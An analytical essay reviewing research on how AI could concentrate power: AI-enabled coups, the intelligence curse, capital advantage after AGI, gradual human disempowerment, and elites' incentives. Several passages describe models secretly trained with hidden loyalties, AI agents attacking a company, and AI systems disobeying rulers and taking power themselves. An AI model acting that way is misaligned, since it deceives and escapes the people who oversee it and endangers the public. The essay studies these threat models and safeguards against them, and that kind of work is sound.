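In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) examine how one person or a small group could use AI to take control of a country. They consider AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as strategy, weapons development and hacking. They think that heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects are the most likely to attempt such a coup, and that it could happen even in an established democracy.

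A leader could replace soldiers and officials, who might refuse an illegal order, with AI systems loyal only to him. Someone at a developer might also secretly train a model to serve his own interests while it appeared to work normally for everyone else, and governments might then adopt it widely. Davidson and colleagues also worry that one project could use AI to speed up its own research and pull far ahead, giving a handful of people abilities that nobody outside could match.

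They propose making rules against using AI in this way, checking for hidden loyalties, and giving several independent groups access to the most powerful systems. Such rules would be hard to enforce on a government that already had the AI, just as Anthropic's restrictions on military use were.

A successful coup would be a disaster for most elites as well as for the public. A president who seized power with loyal AI systems would no longer need the legislators, generals and donors who had shared that power. A chief executive who did the same would displace the president too. Most powerful people therefore have a selfish reason to support safeguards. Competition between AI developers also gives them some protection, because exclusive access to the most powerful AI is hard to get while several developers are only months apart.

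### The intelligence curse

Rulers could neglect their citizens even without a coup. Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that governments and companies invest in people partly because educated workers pay more tax and earn more profit for their employers. Governments also invest in people because they can vote a government out or threaten to overthrow it. If AI did people's work better and more cheaply, the economic reason would disappear, and only the political reason would remain.

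The name refers to the resource curse, the tendency of countries with plentiful oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with more varied economies. A government that can fund itself with oil has less need for a skilled population. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect because it will keep improving, cannot run out, and could replace even the people who manage it.

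Drago and Laine expect companies to automate from the bottom up. Firms would first stop hiring junior staff, then dismiss managers, until only the top executives were left. Eventually, some boards might replace the executives with AI too. Drago and Laine call this step their most speculative, and think human chief executives could keep an advantage for years.

Oil-rich states have treated their citizens very differently. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had a single autocrat for decades. Child deaths in Oman fell from 159 per 1,000 live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog expect such a ruler to share his wealth when he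 thinks he must to stay in power. If AI also protected him from rebellion, he would have less need to share it as Oman's ruler did.

Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes provided 11.5% of revenue in the average country in the OECD, a group of mostly rich states. Natural resources provide about 30% of state revenue in Norway, a third in the Democratic Republic of Congo and 75% in Saudi Arabia. But these shares don't reliably indicate living standards. Norway and Congo have similar shares, yet Norway is among the richest countries in the world, while nearly three-quarters of Congolese people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024.

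Norway already had a stable democracy and an honest civil service when it found oil. Other democracies might likewise share the proceeds of AI if their institutions are sound when it arrives. Drago and Laine think few countries could manage this, and warn that a state that taxed its AI companies to pay everyone an income could fall behind its competitors. But if AI made a country ten times richer, an income scheme that cost a tenth of today's output would cost only 1% of the new total. Foreign competition would then be a poor excuse for refusing to pay for it.

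### Would the owners of capital keep their advantage?

Laine (2024) made a related argument about wealth in *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*. By capital he means productive assets such as factories and data centres, and the money to buy them. He argues that it is surprisingly hard at present to buy talent with money. Talent is scarce, investors struggle to recognise it, and brilliant people often care more about their own projects than about a salary. His example is Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, which started two years before Elon Musk's SpaceX and fell far behind it. Laine describes SpaceX as the poorer of the two, although one reader replied that this was never true.

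AI would make talent much easier to buy. Anyone with enough computing power could run thousands of copies of the best AI researcher and choose what they worked on. The rich could then turn money directly into results, while a gifted person with no money could no longer make a fortune through work. Laine concludes that whoever owned a lot of capital when AI replaced labour would have a permanent advantage. He doubts that politics would undo it, and cites *The Great Leveler*, a history that attributes every large reduction in inequality to total war, violent revolution, state collapse or pandemics.

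This inequality need not leave anyone poor. Laine imagines American billionaires spending 1% of their wealth on people abroad. If their wealth doubled every six months, he calculates that after eight years, or 16 doublings, this 1% could give everyone on Earth the equivalent of $500,000. His main worry is a comfortable society in which nobody can rise and a permanent ruling class decides everything important.

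Laine gives a better explanation of why capital could beat labour than of why the same people would keep the capital. One reader pointed out that Google had more money, chips and data than OpenAI and still fell behind. Laine could answer that Google lost to a small group of unusually skilled people, and that it could have bought their skill if that skill had been available as software. But Google also had a search business to protect, and better AI researchers might not have changed that.

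Owners also need somebody to enforce their property rights. *Keeping capital is the challenge* warns that investors could completely lose control of their investments even if AI never turned against humanity. China's government halted Ant Group's share sale without AI, and a government with an obedient AI army could easily take over a data centre. Rich people who expect AI to secure their fortunes are therefore assuming that no ruler will use it to confiscate those fortunes.

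### How elites could lose control gradually

A ruler or billionaire can gain from AI in these ways only while they control it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that all humans could lose control of society, even if AI improves smoothly and never rebels. They think institutions serve people partly because people steer them, for example by voting and shopping, and partly because they could not work without people. AI would weaken both kinds of influence.

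**The economy.** Wages account for about 60% of American GDP and consumer spending for about 70%, so people do most of the economy's work and, as customers, decide most of what it produces. If AI took over the work, most people would lose the income that gives them this influence. Executives would lose influence because AI systems would propose more decisions than they could review. Suppose an executive can review 20 decisions a day and AI systems propose 2,000. Checking them all would slow her company to a hundredth of the speed of a rival that checks none, but if she checks only 20 and lets the rest through, she sees just 1% of what her company does.

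People might grow richer throughout this process. Kulveit and colleagues call it relative disempowerment when people keep considerable wealth but direct a shrinking share of the economy. Under absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and many people struggle to meet basic needs.

**Culture.** Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so beliefs that ruined their followers' communities tended to die out. AI systems can create ideas and pass them on to each other, so harmful ideas might no longer die out this way. AI could also learn much faster than any advertiser what persuades people. Elites would be susceptible too. A president who got news, advice and companionship from AI could gradually adopt different aims without noticing.

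Governments would adopt AI to keep up with rival states, to save money, and because AI, if they could control it, would not take bribes or build its own faction. Crime might fall and public services might improve. Ministers would still sign laws, but AI would draft them and advise on what existing laws meant. Officials who wanted to check this work would need more AI to understand it.

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that the economy, culture and the state would correct each other's failures. If a government taxed AI companies to support people without jobs, those people would depend on a state that no longer depended on them. If the government controlled what AI could tell people, it would gain power over what they believed. Companies enriched by AI could also lobby against both policies. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan to prevent this.

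Competition could make elites lose control even if their AI is obedient. A billionaire could ask his AI whether he was losing control and how to get it back, but knowing the answer might not help him. If he took decisions back from the AI, his company would lose to others that let AI keep making them. A president would face the same problem with rival states.

Gradual disempowerment depends on continued competition. A ruler or company with no serious rivals could run things slowly enough to understand them. Competition protects elites against a coup by one of their own, but it may also force all of them to hand over their decisions to AI.

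### AI that does not obey

Elites could lose control much faster if AI systems disobeyed them. If agents behaved like the ones that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 but were much more capable, they might be impossible to stop.

In a discussion of *AI-enabled coups* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter argued that a person who seized power with AI would make it very easy for the AI to take power for itself. He would have to trust the AI because he could not easily use people to control it. A ruler who replaces his army with machines no longer risks a mutiny by his soldiers, but he also has no soldiers to send to the data centre if the machines stop obeying.

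An AI system might also try to obey and still hold the real power. One reader of Laine's essay suggested that wealthy people would rely on superintelligent advisers to work out what their wishes meant in practice. The advisers would then make most of the important choices. Better ways to make AI follow instructions would reduce the danger of rebellion but would not remove the pressure to delegate that worries Kulveit and colleagues.

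### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička thinks a quiet slide into disempowerment is unlikely. His 2026 critique covers Kulveit and colleagues' scenario and one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which smaller harms from AI accumulate until society collapses. He objects that in both scenarios each harm makes the next one worse and hardly anyone pushes back.

He describes several ways people could change the course of events. They act on what they believe about a technology, even if it is false, much as customers can ruin a sound bank because they think it is about to fail. Voters who blame AI for job losses may turn against it even if companies cut the jobs for other reasons. Opponents can then organise, and people who earn their living from the AI industry would probably organise to defend it.

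Jedlička also expects countries to diverge. The European Union has a tradition of protecting workers, China's Communist Party can control how AI spreads, and the United States has mostly left that to companies. He finds several different futures, some of them violent, more plausible than a single worldwide decline.

He calls one possible turning point a social singularity, in which people expect transformative AI and suddenly change society in a way that alters AI's development before such AI exists. A prediction that AI will take over could then turn out false because people who believed it acted to prevent a takeover. The company leaders' appeals in September 2026 were partly a response to AI that did not yet exist, but they changed its development too little to count as a social singularity.

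Jedlička is right that a scenario with a passive public leaves out an important possibility, which is that people resist. But he does not estimate how likely resistance is to succeed, and he acknowledges that his framework is not a complete predictive model. He also accepts that gradual disempowerment could continue for a long time before unrest broke out, and that a failed uprising could strengthen the people in power.

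Whether resistance would work depends largely on timing. Strikes work while employers need the strikers, and revolutions often succeed because soldiers refuse to shoot. Kulveit and colleagues consider unrest but expect AI surveillance and weapons to make it much less effective. If they are right, resistance would have to succeed while AI still needed human workers and soldiers, when many people might still think the danger was remote.

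### Should elites promote AI or resist it?

In Acemoglu and Robinson's replacement model, a ruler weighs his chance of keeping power against what he would gain from a technology. With powerful AI, he also has to judge whether it would obey him. Suppose he has a 60% chance of keeping power without AI, a 90% chance with AI that obeys him, and no chance with AI that does not. If he cares only about staying in power, he should adopt AI when he thinks the chance that it will obey is above two-thirds. If AI would also triple what he gains from office, that threshold falls to about 22%. He might then adopt AI that he thought would probably disobey him, which would endanger everyone else too.

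In selectorate theory, a ruler gains from needing fewer supporters, but the supporters just below him risk losing their places. Generals and senior officials therefore have reason to resist AI that could do their jobs, even if it would strengthen their government. They may still fail to stop it, because a general who opposes autonomous weapons can lose his post to one who welcomes them.

Founders and large shareholders have better reasons to promote AI, since they own the systems and, by Laine's argument, their advantage could become permanent. But they may be wrong to assume that ownership will give them the same control once AI is much more powerful. A government could take their companies, or competition could leave them with enormous fortunes but little influence over how anyone uses the systems.

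Those who expect to lose could also be mistaken. A senior official who blocks AI to save his job might have lived better in a country that shared its wealth as Norway does. He might also lose the job anyway if rival states adopted AI. Drago and Laine fear that most people will lose their influence, but they do not conclude that everyone should resist AI. They want to shape it by having developers build AI that makes people more productive and by spreading control of it widely.

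Elites may find it hard to notice in time that they are losing control. Kulveit and colleagues expect rapid growth and efficient government to hide the loss of human influence, so AI might look like a great success to a ruler shortly before he lost control of it. Some rulers may not mind the risk. An ageing leader might gladly accept ten years of greater power from a technology that would later displace his successors.
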